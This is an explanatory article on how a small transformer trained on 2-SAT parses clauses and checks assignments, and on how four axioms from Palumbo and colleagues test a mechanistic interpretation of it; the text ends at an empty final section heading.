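# How a small transformer solves 2-SAT, and how the explanation was tested

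## The 2-SAT task, the trained network and the four tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by describing the computation inside it. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's numerical weights, so nobody knows in advance what procedure they carry out. Researchers in this field hope to produce a mechanistic interpretation, which is a human-readable program meant to describe that procedure step by step. Such programs are easier to propose than to check, and the field has had no settled account of what makes one a correct description.

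In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues offered such an account as a set of axioms. They tried the axioms out on a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The July 2024 preprint dealt with the 2-SAT network. The version at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, has a new title, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. It adds an error-injection experiment and a study of an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face.

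### Two ways to solve 2-SAT

A literal is a variable or its negation. In 2-SAT a clause joins two literals by OR, and a formula joins clauses by AND. An assignment is a choice of True or False for every variable, and the problem is to decide whether any assignment makes the whole formula true. Take

(x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ x₁),

where ∨ stands for OR, ∧ for AND and ¬ for NOT. Setting x₁ to True makes both clauses true whatever x₀ is, so the formula is satisfiable. Now add the clauses (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) and (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₁). Each of the four ways of setting x₀ and x₁ makes exactly one of the four clauses false, and the longer formula is unsatisfiable.

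The obvious way to check whether a formula is satisfiable is to try every assignment. We write φ[a] to mean that formula φ is true under assignment a, so φ is satisfiable if φ[a] holds for at least one a. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, which is 32 for five variables and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

*A Linear-Time Algorithm for Testing the Truth of Certain Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan, 1979) describes a much faster method, which turns the formula into a directed graph, now usually called the implication graph. Each variable contributes two vertices, one for the variable and one for its negation. A clause (u ∨ v) requires at least one of u and v to be true, so it contributes two arrows, ¬u → v and ¬v → u. The two-clause example contains the path ¬x₁ → x₀ → x₁, which means that x₁ cannot be False. No arrow leaves x₁, so there is no contradiction. The two extra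 clauses add the path x₁ → x₀ → ¬x₁, so x₁ and ¬x₁ now imply each other, which is a contradiction.

Aspvall and colleagues proved that a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when this happens to some variable: when a literal and its complement lie in the same strong component, a maximal group of vertices in which arrows lead from any member to any other. One half of the proof is short. If x leads to ¬x and ¬x leads to x, then either value for x forces the opposite value. For the other half they gave a procedure that works through the strong components in a suitable order and marks them true or false. It either runs into a component that contains a contradictory pair or finishes with a satisfying assignment. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of variables plus the number of clauses. (This depends on the clauses being short. With three literals per clause the problem is NP-complete,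 which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check.)

For the formulas in this study, which have ten clauses and at most five variables, the difference in speed hardly matters. The implication graph has at most 10 vertices and 20 arrows, and brute force needs at most 320 checks of a clause against an assignment. A network trained only on formulas and correct answers might therefore have learned either method, or a statistical shortcut that works on most formulas but follows no principle. The network's shape weakly suggests brute force, because following a chain of arrows takes several steps in sequence, and a network with two blocks can do few of those but can make many checks in parallel. Correct answers can't settle the question, since they look the same whichever method produced them. Palumbo and colleagues concluded from the network's internals that it contains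 a parser followed by an approximate form of brute-force evaluation, and the axioms are meant to test claims of that kind.

### The data and the network

Palumbo and colleagues assembled one million satisfiable and one million unsatisfiable formulas, labelled by Z3, an automatic logic solver, so blind guessing scores 50%. They trained the network on 60% of the formulas, or 1.2 million. There are more than 10¹⁵ sequences of ten different clauses over five variables, even when (x₀ ∨ x₁) and (x₁ ∨ x₀) count as the same clause, so a network that had only memorised its training set would be of little use on new formulas.

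A clause on two different variables is true under three of the four settings of those variables. A given assignment therefore satisfies ten random clauses with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056, so a formula has on average 1.8 satisfying assignments out of 32. The study's data have an enforced balance, so this average does not apply to them exactly, but it suggests that a satisfiable formula of this size often has only a few satisfying assignments. A method that overlooked a few assignments would sometimes miss the only one that works.

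The network has two blocks. The input is a formula, written as a sequence of symbols called tokens that ends with a colon. At each token's position, the network holds a vector of 128 numbers, which each block updates in turn. Attention brings information to one position from others, in proportions that depend on the contents of the vectors. Each channel for doing this is called an attention head, and the first block has one head while the second has four. A layer of 512 hidden neurons follows the attention. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at its position and fires more or less strongly depending on the result. At the final colon, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the higher logit.

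After 1,000 epochs, or full passes through the training data, the network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly, making an error on about one formula in 400. A faithful description of the network has to allow for these errors.

Palumbo and colleagues set aside a separate 200,000 formulas for the analysis. They also split these 60/40, leaving 80,000 test formulas for checking the explanation.

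### Matching the network to a program

The axioms adapt abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised in the late 1970s. It is a way to reason about what a program does without following every exact value. For example, the signs of two factors are enough to tell whether their product is negative, so −7 × 3 becomes "minus times plus", which gives "minus". An abstraction function maps −7 to "minus", and a concretization function maps "minus" back to the set of negative numbers. The abstract calculation is a good stand-in for the real one if abstracting the inputs and then calculating gives the same result as calculating and then abstracting the output.

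Palumbo and colleagues treat the neural network as the exact program and the mechanistic interpretation as the abstract one. They cut both into the same number of consecutive components. At each cut, an abstraction map α converts the network's activations into a value that the interpretation uses, such as a list of clauses, and a concretization map γ converts such a value into activations. In the classical theory, "minus" may stand for infinitely many numbers, but here γ must supply one definite set of activations, because the rest of the network can't run on anything else. Unlike the classical theory, this one also lets the network and the interpretation disagree on a small share of inputs, up to a failure rate ε.

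The network has components t₁ to tₙ, and the program has components p₁ to pₙ. Tᵢ denotes the first i components of the network, and Pᵢ the first i components of the program. Rᵢ is the rest of the network after component i, and T is the whole network, so Rᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = T(x) for any input x, with T₀(x) = x. The maps at cut i are αᵢ and γᵢ, and α₀ converts the input into the form the program takes.

A worked case makes the four axioms easier to follow, and a simplified program with three components will do. Its parser, p₁, turns tokens into a list of clauses. Then p₂ tries that list under all 32 assignments and returns the set of those that make it true, and p₃ answers "satisfiable" if the set has any member. Suppose that the parser corresponds to the network's first block, p₂ to the second block as far as its hidden neurons, and p₃ to the remainder. The input is

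(x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₀ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ x₄).

The first two clauses force x₀ to be True. The next four force x₁ to be False, x₂ True, x₃ False and x₄ False, one after another, and the last four are true under those values. So the only satisfying assignment, in order from x₀ to x₄, is TFTFF.

### The four axioms

Each axiom is an equation that must hold at every cut i with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution. The equivalence tests (Axioms 1 and 2) compare the network's internal states with the program's.

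**Axiom 1, prefix equivalence:** αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Pᵢ(α₀(x))

Running the network up to cut i and translating its state must give the same result as running the program from the input up to the same cut. For the example at i = 1, the first block processes the tokens, α₁ translates the resulting activations into a list of clauses, and that list must match the parser's. At i = 2, the network runs as far as the hidden neurons, and α₂ translates their activations into the set of assignments that succeeded. This set must be {TFTFF}, which is what the program computes from the tokens.

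The match has to be exact. If α₁ yielded (x₀ ∨ x₃) as the seventh clause when the formula has (x₀ ∨ x₄), the formula would count as a failure of Axiom 1 at i = 1. This is true even though TFTFF would still be the only satisfying assignment, so a correct answer would stay correct.

**Axiom 2, component equivalence:** αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))

Here the program does not start from the input. It takes over the network's own state at the previous cut, in translation, and performs a single step. At i = 2, α₁ reads a clause list out of the first block's activations, p₂ works out which assignments satisfy that list, and the result must agree with what α₂ reads from the hidden neurons. Keep the imaginary slip in the seventh clause. Given the list with (x₀ ∨ x₃) in it, p₂ still returns {TFTFF}, and if the hidden neurons indicate {TFTFF} too, this test passes. Axiom 2 judges one step at a time,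 on the material that the network actually hands to that step. (At i = 1 there is no earlier step, and Axioms 1 and 2 are the same equation.)

The replaceability tests (Axioms 3 and 4) put program steps into the network and check whether its output changes.

**Axiom 3, prefix replaceability:** Rᵢ(γᵢ(Pᵢ(α₀(x)))) = T(x)

The program replaces everything in the network up to cut i. For the example at i = 1, the parser produces the ten clauses from the tokens, γ₁ converts them into activations like those the first block would produce, and the real second block runs on those activations. At i = 2, the program also computes {TFTFF}, γ₂ sets the hidden neurons to match, and only the part of the network after those neurons runs. If the unaltered network answers "satisfiable" on this formula, the hybrid must too.

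**Axiom 4, component replaceability:** Rᵢ(γᵢ(pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) = T(x)

The component test replaces only one component with its counterpart and keeps the real network on both sides. At i = 2, the first block runs as usual, α₁ translates its state into clauses, p₂ finds the assignments that satisfy them, γ₂ translates the result back, and the rest of the network completes the run. A translation error can change the answer. Suppose that α₁ yields (x₁ ∨ x₄) as the tenth clause instead of (¬x₃ ∨ x₄). TFTFF makes (x₁ ∨ x₄) false, so p₂ returns an empty set, γ₂ sets the neurons to the pattern for "no assignment works", and the answer probably flips to "unsatisfiable". This error does not affect Axiom 3 at the same cut, because there the program starts from the tokens and does not use α₁. Prefix and component tests can therefore give different results for the same formula, and success on the component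 tests does not guarantee success on the prefix tests either.

Both kinds of test are needed because each covers a weakness of the other. If α can read a value from the activations, the network holds that value at that point, but the later parts might not use it. Replaceability tests this by swapping in activations built by γ, which contain the program's value and nothing else specific to the input. If the output stays the same on nearly every formula, the later parts evidently needed only the program's value to give the same answers. But a yes-or-no output can stay the same despite quite a lot of internal error, as the seventh clause shows. Equivalence compares the states directly, so it is much harder to pass by luck.

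The right-hand side of Axioms 3 and 4 is T(x), the network's own answer, and none of the four axioms uses Z3's answer. A replacement therefore has to preserve the network's answer even when it is wrong. At its error rate, the trained network would get about 190 of 80,000 formulas wrong, and a 2-SAT algorithm that is always correct would describe the network incorrectly on each of them.

### What the definition takes as given

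Whether a program passes depends on where it and the network are cut into components. If each is treated as a single component, the axioms require only that the two give the same answers. The implication-graph algorithm and brute force would then both pass as explanations of this network on about 99.76% of formulas, although they are quite different procedures and at most one of them can resemble what the network does internally. Each further cut adds an intermediate value that the program has to get right, which makes the claim more specific.

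The definition also depends on a distribution of inputs, and ε has no meaning until one is chosen. The tests on the 2-SAT network use formulas like those in its data, with ten clauses and up to five variables. This seems a fair choice, since the network never trained on anything else, but a program that passes on these formulas might fail on other kinds.

The four axioms don't measure readability. A "program" that copies the network's own arithmetic, with α and γ leaving everything unchanged, satisfies all four without a single failure but explains nothing. Palumbo and colleagues leave it to human judgement whether a program is simple enough to be an explanation. That is probably unavoidable, and it means that the tests can show that a description is accurate but not that it is helpful.

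### Estimating ε

Palumbo and colleagues cannot run the axioms on every possible formula, so they estimate the failure rate from a sample. They apply a test to the 80,000 test formulas, count the failures, and report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval as ε. The interval is one-sided because it only needs to guard against a lucky sample that makes an explanation look better than it is. The reported ε is therefore a little higher than the share of failures in the sample.

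The case of no failures needs working out, since it is the best result a test can give. If the true failure rate is ε and the formulas are independent draws, the chance that all 80,000 pass is (1 − ε)^80,000. The upper limit is the value of ε at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − ε)^80,000 = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/80,000) ≈ 0.0000374.

At a failure rate of 0.0000374, one would expect about three failures in 80,000 formulas, and the chance of seeing none would be one in twenty. An ε of 0.0000374 therefore means that the network and the program agreed on every test formula, and it is the lowest value a test of this size can produce. A single failure would raise ε to about 0.0000593.

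## First block: from tokens to clauses

The first block and the parser that describes it both receive each clause as four tokens: an opening parenthesis, two literals and a closing parenthesis. A negated variable such as ¬x₄ is a single token. There are no tokens for ∨ or ∧, since the two literals are always joined by OR and the clauses by AND. Ten clauses fill positions 0 to 39, and the colon where the network gives its answer (the readout token) is at position 40.

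If we number the clauses from 0, clause i has its literals at positions 4i + 1 and 4i + 2. In the example formula, (x₀ ∨ x₄) is the seventh clause, so i = 6 and the tokens are:

| Position | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | x₀ | x₄ | ) |

Before the first block runs, the vector at position 26 depends only on the token x₄ and on the position itself. Any information about x₀ has to come from position 25 through attention. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the second literal is the earliest position where the whole clause can be represented. Palumbo and colleagues found that the first block combines the clause there. In the block's single attention head, the second literal of each clause attends mostly to itself and to the literal just before it, and the second block later reads the clauses from these ten positions.

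### How attention picks out the right literal

For each position that receives information, the head scores every position it can draw on. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving weights that add up to 1. Parsing requires weights that depend on more than the tokens. In the example formula, x₀ occurs at positions 1, 5 and 25, but only the one at position 25 belongs with the x₄ at position 26. If the scores depended only on the tokens, all three would get the same weight.

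Palumbo and colleagues therefore separated the effect of the tokens from the effect of their positions. This is possible because the vector that enters the block at each position is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. Call these t and p at the source, which supplies the information, and t′ and p′ at the destination, which receives it. With W as the head's matrix of learned weights, the score is

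(t + p)ᵀW(t′ + p′) = tᵀWt′ + tᵀWp′ + pᵀWt′ + pᵀWp′.

The first term depends only on the two tokens. The second depends on the source's token and the destination's position, the third on the source's position and the destination's token, and the last only on the two positions.

For second literals, most of the attention pattern comes from the position-to-position term together with low scores for parentheses. In the first several clauses, the position-to-position term favours parenthesis positions, especially those of opening parentheses. But the parenthesis tokens score low enough to cancel this advantage, so second literals attend to the first literal of their clause. Which literal is at the source makes little difference.

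The pattern is irregular when the second literal is x₀ or ¬x₀, especially in the first clause, where the usual preferences do not hold. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that precise preferences matter less there because everything to the left of the second literal belongs to the same clause.

The separate preferences don't show where attention goes in a complete formula, so the next step was to add them together for the average case. This assumes that each literal position holds one of the ten literals, chosen uniformly at random, and that the parentheses stay fixed. Since a score is a sum of four terms, its average is the sum of their averages, which can be computed directly from the head's weights. For example, between two different literal positions, the token-to-token term is an average over all 100 pairs of literals, while the position-to-position term is a fixed number. After softmax,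 the two literals of the clause dominate the attention at each of the ten destinations.

This is good evidence about typical formulas, but the softmax of average scores differs from the average of the softmax weights, because exponentiation magnifies high scores. Either average could also hide some formulas on which the parser fails.

A worst-case bound closes the gap. Fix the second literal of a clause, and let m be the lowest score that any first literal could receive from it. For every other position j that the second literal can attend to, let Mⱼ be the highest score that any token allowed there could receive. The weight on the first literal is then at least

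exp(m) / (exp(m) + Σⱼ exp(Mⱼ)),

where the sum includes the second literal's own position. For the weight on the clause as a whole, the second literal's own term goes into the numerator as well. Repeating this for all ten possible second literals and keeping the lowest result gives a guarantee for every formula. The calculation is small because each score depends on just one source and one destination. For the last clause it takes about 2,100 scores, although there are 10²⁰ ways to fill the twenty literal positions of a formula.

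The bound is also pessimistic, since it assumes that every competing position holds the token that would draw the most attention there. Even so, most of the attention stays on the clause for every formula, except in the first clause. This exception is harmless because the second literal of the first clause, at position 2, can attend only to positions 0, 1 and 2. Any attention that leaves the clause's literals must therefore go to the opening parenthesis at position 0, which is the same in every formula.

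A moderate difference in scores is enough to produce this concentration. The second literal of the last clause can attend to 37 positions besides the two literals of its own clause. If those two each scored 3 higher than every other position, they would together hold about 52% of the weight. With a margin of 5, they would hold about 89%. Even when they hold most of the weight, some information from other clauses can leak in, which matters for the test results.

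### What the colon collects

In the first block, the colon instead spreads its attention almost evenly over all 41 positions. Exactly uniform attention would give each position 1/41, or 0.0244. Using a similar worst-case calculation, Palumbo and colleagues showed that no token in any formula gets less than about 0.0209 or more than 0.0285. The highest possible score therefore exceeds the lowest by only about 0.16, far too little to single out a clause.

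Near-uniform attention gives the colon an approximate count of each literal in the formula but doesn't show which literals share a clause. The unsatisfiable four-clause formula from earlier, (x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₁), contains each of its four literals twice. So does (x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₁), which is satisfied when x₀ is True and x₁ is False. The counts alone therefore can't determine whether a formula is satisfiable, although they might still correlate with the answer.

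### Translating between vectors and clauses

The program's version of the first block is a single line of Python. For each i from 0 to 9, it returns the pair of literals at positions 4i + 1 and 4i + 2. For the example formula, the result is a list of ten pairs that starts with (x₀, x₁) and (x₀, ¬x₁).

To compare this list with the network's activations, Palumbo and colleagues built a canonical clause vector for every ordered pair of literals, 100 in all. To get the vector for (x₀ ∨ x₄), they made a formula out of ten copies of that clause and ran it through the first block. They masked the attention so that each second literal could attend only to its own clause, including the parentheses. They then averaged the block's output over the ten second-literal positions to even out differences that depend only on the clause's position.

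The abstraction map α₁ uses these vectors as a dictionary. To find the seventh clause, for example, it measures the cosine similarity between the first block's actual output at position 26 and each canonical vector. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The most similar entry gives the clause. The map finds the other nine clauses in the same way, using the outputs at the other second-literal positions.

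This method has an advantage over probing, a common technique in which researchers train a classifier to read a feature from a network's activations. Critics of probing have asked whether a successful classifier shows that the network represents the feature, or only that the classifier has learned to compute it. That concern is weaker here because α₁ is not itself trained. It also uses only one position at a time, so if it recovers x₀ from position 26, the attention head must have moved x₀ there.

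The concretization map γ₁ works in the other direction. It starts with the first block's mean output at each position over the training formulas, then replaces the vectors at the ten second-literal positions with the canonical vectors for the program's clauses. All other positions, including the colon, keep the same mean vectors for every formula, so the second block has only the clauses to work from.

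### The test results

At the first cut the prefix and component tests coincide, for replaceability as well as for equivalence. One score for each would therefore be enough, but Palumbo and colleagues scored equivalence in two ways:

| Test on the first component | ε |
|---|---|
| Equivalence, ignoring the order of literals in a clause | 0.0000374 |
| Equivalence, enforcing the order | 0.849 |
| Replaceability | 0.0418 |

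α₁ recovered the right pair of literals, in either order, for all 800,000 clauses in the 80,000 test formulas.

When the order of literals within a clause counts, about 85% of formulas fail because α₁ swaps the literals in at least one clause, for example by returning (x₄ ∨ x₀) for (x₀ ∨ x₄). If swaps were independent, α₁ would be getting the order right in about 83% of clauses. Guessing would get all ten clauses right in only about one formula in a thousand, so the vectors do carry some information about order, though it is unreliable.

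Ignoring the order is reasonable because (x₀ ∨ x₄) and (x₄ ∨ x₀) are true under exactly the same assignments, so training did not push the network to record which literal came first. But it changes the claim being tested. The near-perfect score is for a parser that returns unordered pairs, and the Python line, taken literally, describes the network badly. For a task in which order mattered, such as parsing "x₀ implies x₄", an ε of 0.849 would be enough to reject the interpretation.

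The replaceability result is weaker. When γ₁ supplied the input to the second block, the answer changed on about 4% of the 80,000 test formulas, or roughly 3,250. The original network gets only about 190 formulas wrong, so at most that many changes can be corrections, and at least 94% of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The real activations must therefore contain something that helps the second block and that the canonical vectors lack.

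The damage has two obvious candidate causes. The first is the loss of information from other clauses. Attention at a second literal falls mostly, but not entirely, on its own clause, and the mask removes the rest. The second is the loss of the colon's own vector, which carries a rough count of literals and which γ₁ replaces with a constant. The replaceability score does not separate the two, and it can't rule out that some of the damage comes from averaging over positions. Equivalence was unlikely to detect any of this, because a small admixture in a vector rarely changes which dictionary entry is closest.

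The list of clauses is enough to reproduce the network's answer about 96% of the time. This strongly supports calling the first block a parser, but the remaining cases mean that the block also passes on information a parser would not.

Palumbo and colleagues did not interpret the first block's layer of hidden neurons (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP). They worked from the block's output, which their tests support describing as a canonical vector for each clause and constants elsewhere. This description is all they need to analyse the second block.

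The layer may well be important, because its hidden neurons are well suited to turning two literals into a distinct signal for the pair. Later steps need to respond to particular pairs, since a clause is false under an assignment only when both of its literals are false. This is a guess that the tests don't address. The canonical vectors already include the hidden neurons' output, and the first cut comes after the whole block, so the scores measure how well the parser describes the block's output but not how the neurons help produce it.

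## Second block: checking assignments and combining the results

After the first block, the clauses are represented at ten positions, and the second block has to turn them into one answer at the colon. Palumbo and colleagues found that the logits for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" are negatives of each other, so the first, the SAT logit, determines the answer. The network outputs "satisfiable" when this logit is above zero.

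The SAT logit is a weighted sum of the numbers at the colon. Several parts of the network add to those numbers, so each part's direct contribution to the logit can be calculated. The direct contribution from the second block's attention always lowers the logit, by less than 6. Only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons matter, and all 34 raise the logit.

Each of these evaluating neurons computes a weighted sum, called its pre-activation, and then applies ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into 0. The weight from each evaluating neuron to the SAT logit is above 2.9, so an output of 1 raises the logit by more than 2.9 and an output of 0 has no effect. The network is therefore biased towards "unsatisfiable" unless some of the 34 neurons fire. This fits brute force, where the answer is "unsatisfiable" unless some assignment satisfies the formula.

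### How one neuron can check an assignment

An assignment fails if it makes even one clause false. Ten possible clauses on two different variables are false under TFTFF, one for each pair of variables, including (¬x₀ ∨ x₁), (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₂) and (x₃ ∨ x₄). A neuron can compute φ[TFTFF] if any one of these clauses is enough to switch it off.

The neuron gets its information about the clauses through the second block's four attention heads. Suppose that the heads attend from the colon only to the ten clause positions, and that each position holds the canonical vector for its clause. Let nᵢ be the number of times clause i occurs in the formula, and let eₕᵢ be the exponential of its attention score in head h. Let vₕᵢ be the amount that head h would add to the neuron's pre-activation if all its attention fell on clause i. Then the pre-activation is

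b + Σₕ (Σᵢ nᵢeₕᵢvₕᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢeₕᵢ),

where b includes everything that stays the same from one formula to the next. The formula enters only through the counts nᵢ, so the order of the clauses makes no difference, just as it makes no difference to whether the formula is true.

A simplified example shows how this can work, using convenient numbers rather than the network's measured weights. Let b be 1, and let one head attend equally to all ten clauses. Let v be −20 for each clause that is false under the neuron's assignment and 0 for every other clause. Each false clause then adds −20/10 = −2 to the pre-activation, which is 1 with no false clauses and −1 with one. ReLU turns every negative value into 0.

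Here are three such neurons, each built for a different assignment, on the example formula from the first part of the explanation:

| Neuron's assignment | Clauses it makes false | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTFF | none | 1 | 1 |
| TFTFT | (x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) | −1 | 0 |
| FFFFF | (x₀ ∨ x₁), (x₁ ∨ x₂), (x₀ ∨ x₄), (x₂ ∨ x₃) | −7 | 0 |

The attention doesn't have to be exactly equal, because a single false clause switches the neuron off as long as it receives at least 5% of the attention (−20 × 0.05 cancels the bias of 1). But the construction depends on the length of the formula, since attention computes an average rather than a total. With 25 clauses, each would get 4% of the attention, so one false clause would leave the pre-activation at 0.2 and the neuron would fire for an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula.

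### Two descriptions of the 34 neurons

The real neurons don't divide up the assignments as neatly as this. Palumbo and colleagues gave two descriptions of when each one fires. The disjunction-only description is a plain OR of φ[a] terms, such as φ[FFFFF] ∨ φ[FFFFT]. The decision-tree description uses a few yes-or-no tests of which assignments satisfy the formula, and it can include exceptions, as in φ[FFFFF] ∧ ¬φ[TTTTT]. (Both examples are made up to show the form.) With either description, the program's last step is an OR over all 34 neurons, so it outputs "satisfiable" if at least one should fire.

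There is a reason to expect a plain OR to be only approximate. A neuron that draws on a single attention head cannot compute φ[a] ∨ φ[b] exactly for two different assignments. To see why, take two clauses A and A′ that are false under a but true under b, and two clauses B and B′ that are false under b but true under a. Start with eight clauses that are true under both assignments, and complete the formula in four ways:

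| Last two clauses | φ[a] | φ[b] | Should the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | False | True | Yes |
| B and B′ | True | False | Yes |
| A and B | False | False | No |
| A′ and B′ | False | False | No |

With one head, multiplying the pre-activation by the positive denominator Σᵢ nᵢeᵢ keeps its sign and gives a sum to which each clause adds a fixed amount. The first two formulas together contain exactly the same clauses as the last two, so the two pairs have the same total. But this total must be positive for the first pair and zero or less for the second, which is impossible.

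Four heads with different attention patterns can overcome this limit, because the pre-activation is then a sum of fractions with different denominators. It is still harder for a neuron to respond correctly to several assignments than to one, and some of its errors may follow a pattern that a tree with exceptions can describe.

### Reading and writing the neurons

To test the descriptions, Palumbo and colleagues made the second cut just after the hidden neurons. The abstraction map α₂ treats an evaluating neuron as True if its output is above 0.5, which gives 34 Booleans. The concretization map γ₂ turns Booleans back into neuron outputs, writing a value of 2 into each neuron that should fire according to the program.

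To test the last component on its own, α₂ is applied to the real neurons and the program takes the OR of the results. The answer matches the network's with an ε of 0.00433, which corresponds to a little over 300 mismatches in the 80,000 test formulas. Some mismatches are expected because the network adds up the neurons' actual outputs, while a threshold of 0.5 ignores how strongly each one fires.

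The second component has to predict the 34 Booleans from the clauses:

| Test on the second component | Decision trees, ε | Disjunctions only, ε |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of hidden states | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| Replaceability | 0.0128 | 0.00290 |
| Replaceability without the amplified value of 2 | 0.249 | 0.135 |

The prefix and component tests coincide here too, because α₁'s only errors were in the order of literals, which doesn't affect whether an assignment satisfies a clause.

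A formula passes the equivalence test only if all 34 Booleans agree. Unsatisfiable formulas almost always pass, because no φ[a] is true for them and the real neurons almost always stay below the threshold, as the score for the last component implies. Nearly all the mismatches must therefore occur on satisfiable formulas. If half of the test formulas are satisfiable, as in the network's data, the disjunctions get at least one neuron wrong on about 61% of the satisfiable formulas, and the trees on about 36%.

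These failure rates are high for whole formulas, but the error per neuron is much smaller. If mistakes on different neurons were independent, the disjunctions would predict a given neuron correctly on roughly 97% of satisfiable formulas, and the trees on roughly 99%. So the descriptions capture most of what the neurons do, but they often mispredict the full pattern of firing.

Replaceability is much better because most of these errors don't change the output of the final OR. If three neurons should fire and the program turns on only two of them, the answer usually stays the same.

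The good scores also depend on the value that γ₂ writes. Attention can lower the SAT logit by almost 6, and an evaluating neuron's weight can be as low as about 2.9, so a single neuron may need an output of about 2 to outweigh attention. This is probably why the amplified value helps so much. Without it, the disjunctions change the network's answer on about 13% of formulas, most of which are presumably satisfiable formulas that turn on only one or two neurons. The real network must still outweigh attention's effect on these formulas, perhaps because the neurons fire more strongly or because several respond to the same assignment. The 34 Booleans don't record how strongly neurons fire, so γ₂ substitutes a fixed value that the researchers chose.

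### Why the output cannot identify the method

The disjunctions do better than the trees on replaceability, although they match the hidden neurons less well. Palumbo and colleagues list both descriptions neuron by neuron, so a reader can look into this by hand. All 32 assignments appear in the list of disjunctions.

The disjunction-only program therefore decides satisfiability exactly. If a formula has a satisfying assignment, some neuron's description includes it and comes out true; otherwise every description is false. So the program can disagree with the network only where the network is wrong, provided that the final part of the network reads the written values as intended. The program's ε of 0.00290 corresponds to about 207 failures, and chance could easily account for the difference from the roughly 190 mistakes expected of the network.

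Any other correct solver would score equally well. For example, the second component could run the implication-graph algorithm of Aspvall and colleagues, then set all 34 Booleans to True if the formula is satisfiable and to False if it is not. Once γ₂ had written those values into the network, the answer would again differ only where the original network was wrong. The replaceability score would be about 0.003, even though this program never checks an assignment.

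The equivalence test does tell them apart. In the real network, all 34 neurons would almost never fire at once, so the implication-graph version would fail on nearly every satisfiable formula, giving an ε of about 0.5. Compared with that baseline, 0.309 and 0.182 are evidence for enumeration. They show that the neurons' firing pattern depends on which assignments work, which a solver based on the implication graph would not need, and that the descriptions often predict the whole pattern.

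Equivalence compares only the values at the cut, so it doesn't show how the second block computes them. The network's architecture weakly suggested brute force from the start, and here it gives more specific support. Only one round of attention and one ReLU lie between the clause vectors and the neurons' outputs, and these are enough for the kind of check in the simplified construction.

### Two assignments missing from the trees

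The same pencil-and-paper check gives a different result for the decision trees. Two of the 32 assignments, TFTFF and TTTFT, never appear in them as a reason for a neuron to fire. A formula that only one of these assignments satisfies should therefore defeat the program. Here is one:

(x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₀ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₀ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₀ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂).

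As in the earlier example, the first six clauses fix all five variables and the last four are true under the resulting values, so TFTFF is the only solution. φ[TFTFF] is therefore true and the other 31 terms are false. Given these values, every tree predicts that its neuron will not activate, and the program wrongly classifies the formula as unsatisfiable. It makes the same mistake on the earlier example.

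The paper mentions using Z3 to check completeness. The trees as printed would fail a check that every satisfiable formula turns on at least one neuron, because this formula would be a counterexample.

The gap could explain most of the difference in replaceability. The trees' ε of 0.0128 corresponds to about 970 failures, about 760 more than the disjunctions have. Since the network makes only about 190 mistakes, most of the trees' failures must be on formulas that the network classifies correctly. The two missing assignments would produce around 760 extra failures if about 30% of satisfiable formulas had exactly one solution and those solutions were spread evenly over the 32 assignments. The 30% figure is plausible for formulas of this size, but only a rough estimate.

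### How far enumeration can go

Checking every assignment in parallel works here because there are only 32. With one neuron per assignment, nine variables would use all 512 hidden neurons, and each further variable would double the number needed. Having each neuron handle several assignments would reduce that number somewhat, but would introduce the difficulty with OR described above.

Other networks trained on satisfiability problems seem to work differently. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) examines graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a graph that represents the formula. It explains their behaviour by comparing them to approximation algorithms based on continuous relaxation, which let variables take values between True and False while searching for a good solution.

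Transformers can also search one step at a time if they can write out intermediate steps. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) constructs a seven-layer transformer that solves 3-SAT, the harder problem with three literals per clause. It tries a value for a variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Like the 2-SAT network, it processes all the clauses in parallel, but it explores assignments in sequence. The number of parameters grows only with the square of the number of variables, but the length of the written search can grow exponentially.

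For p variables, that search takes at most p × 2ᵖ⁺¹ steps, or 20,480 when p is 10. Pan and colleagues found that 8p × 2^(0.08p) steps were usually enough, which is about 139 for ten variables. They also trained transformers on written-out searches of this kind. The models could solve formulas from new distributions when the number of variables was one they had been trained on, but had difficulty with other numbers of variables.

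## What the four tests can and cannot show

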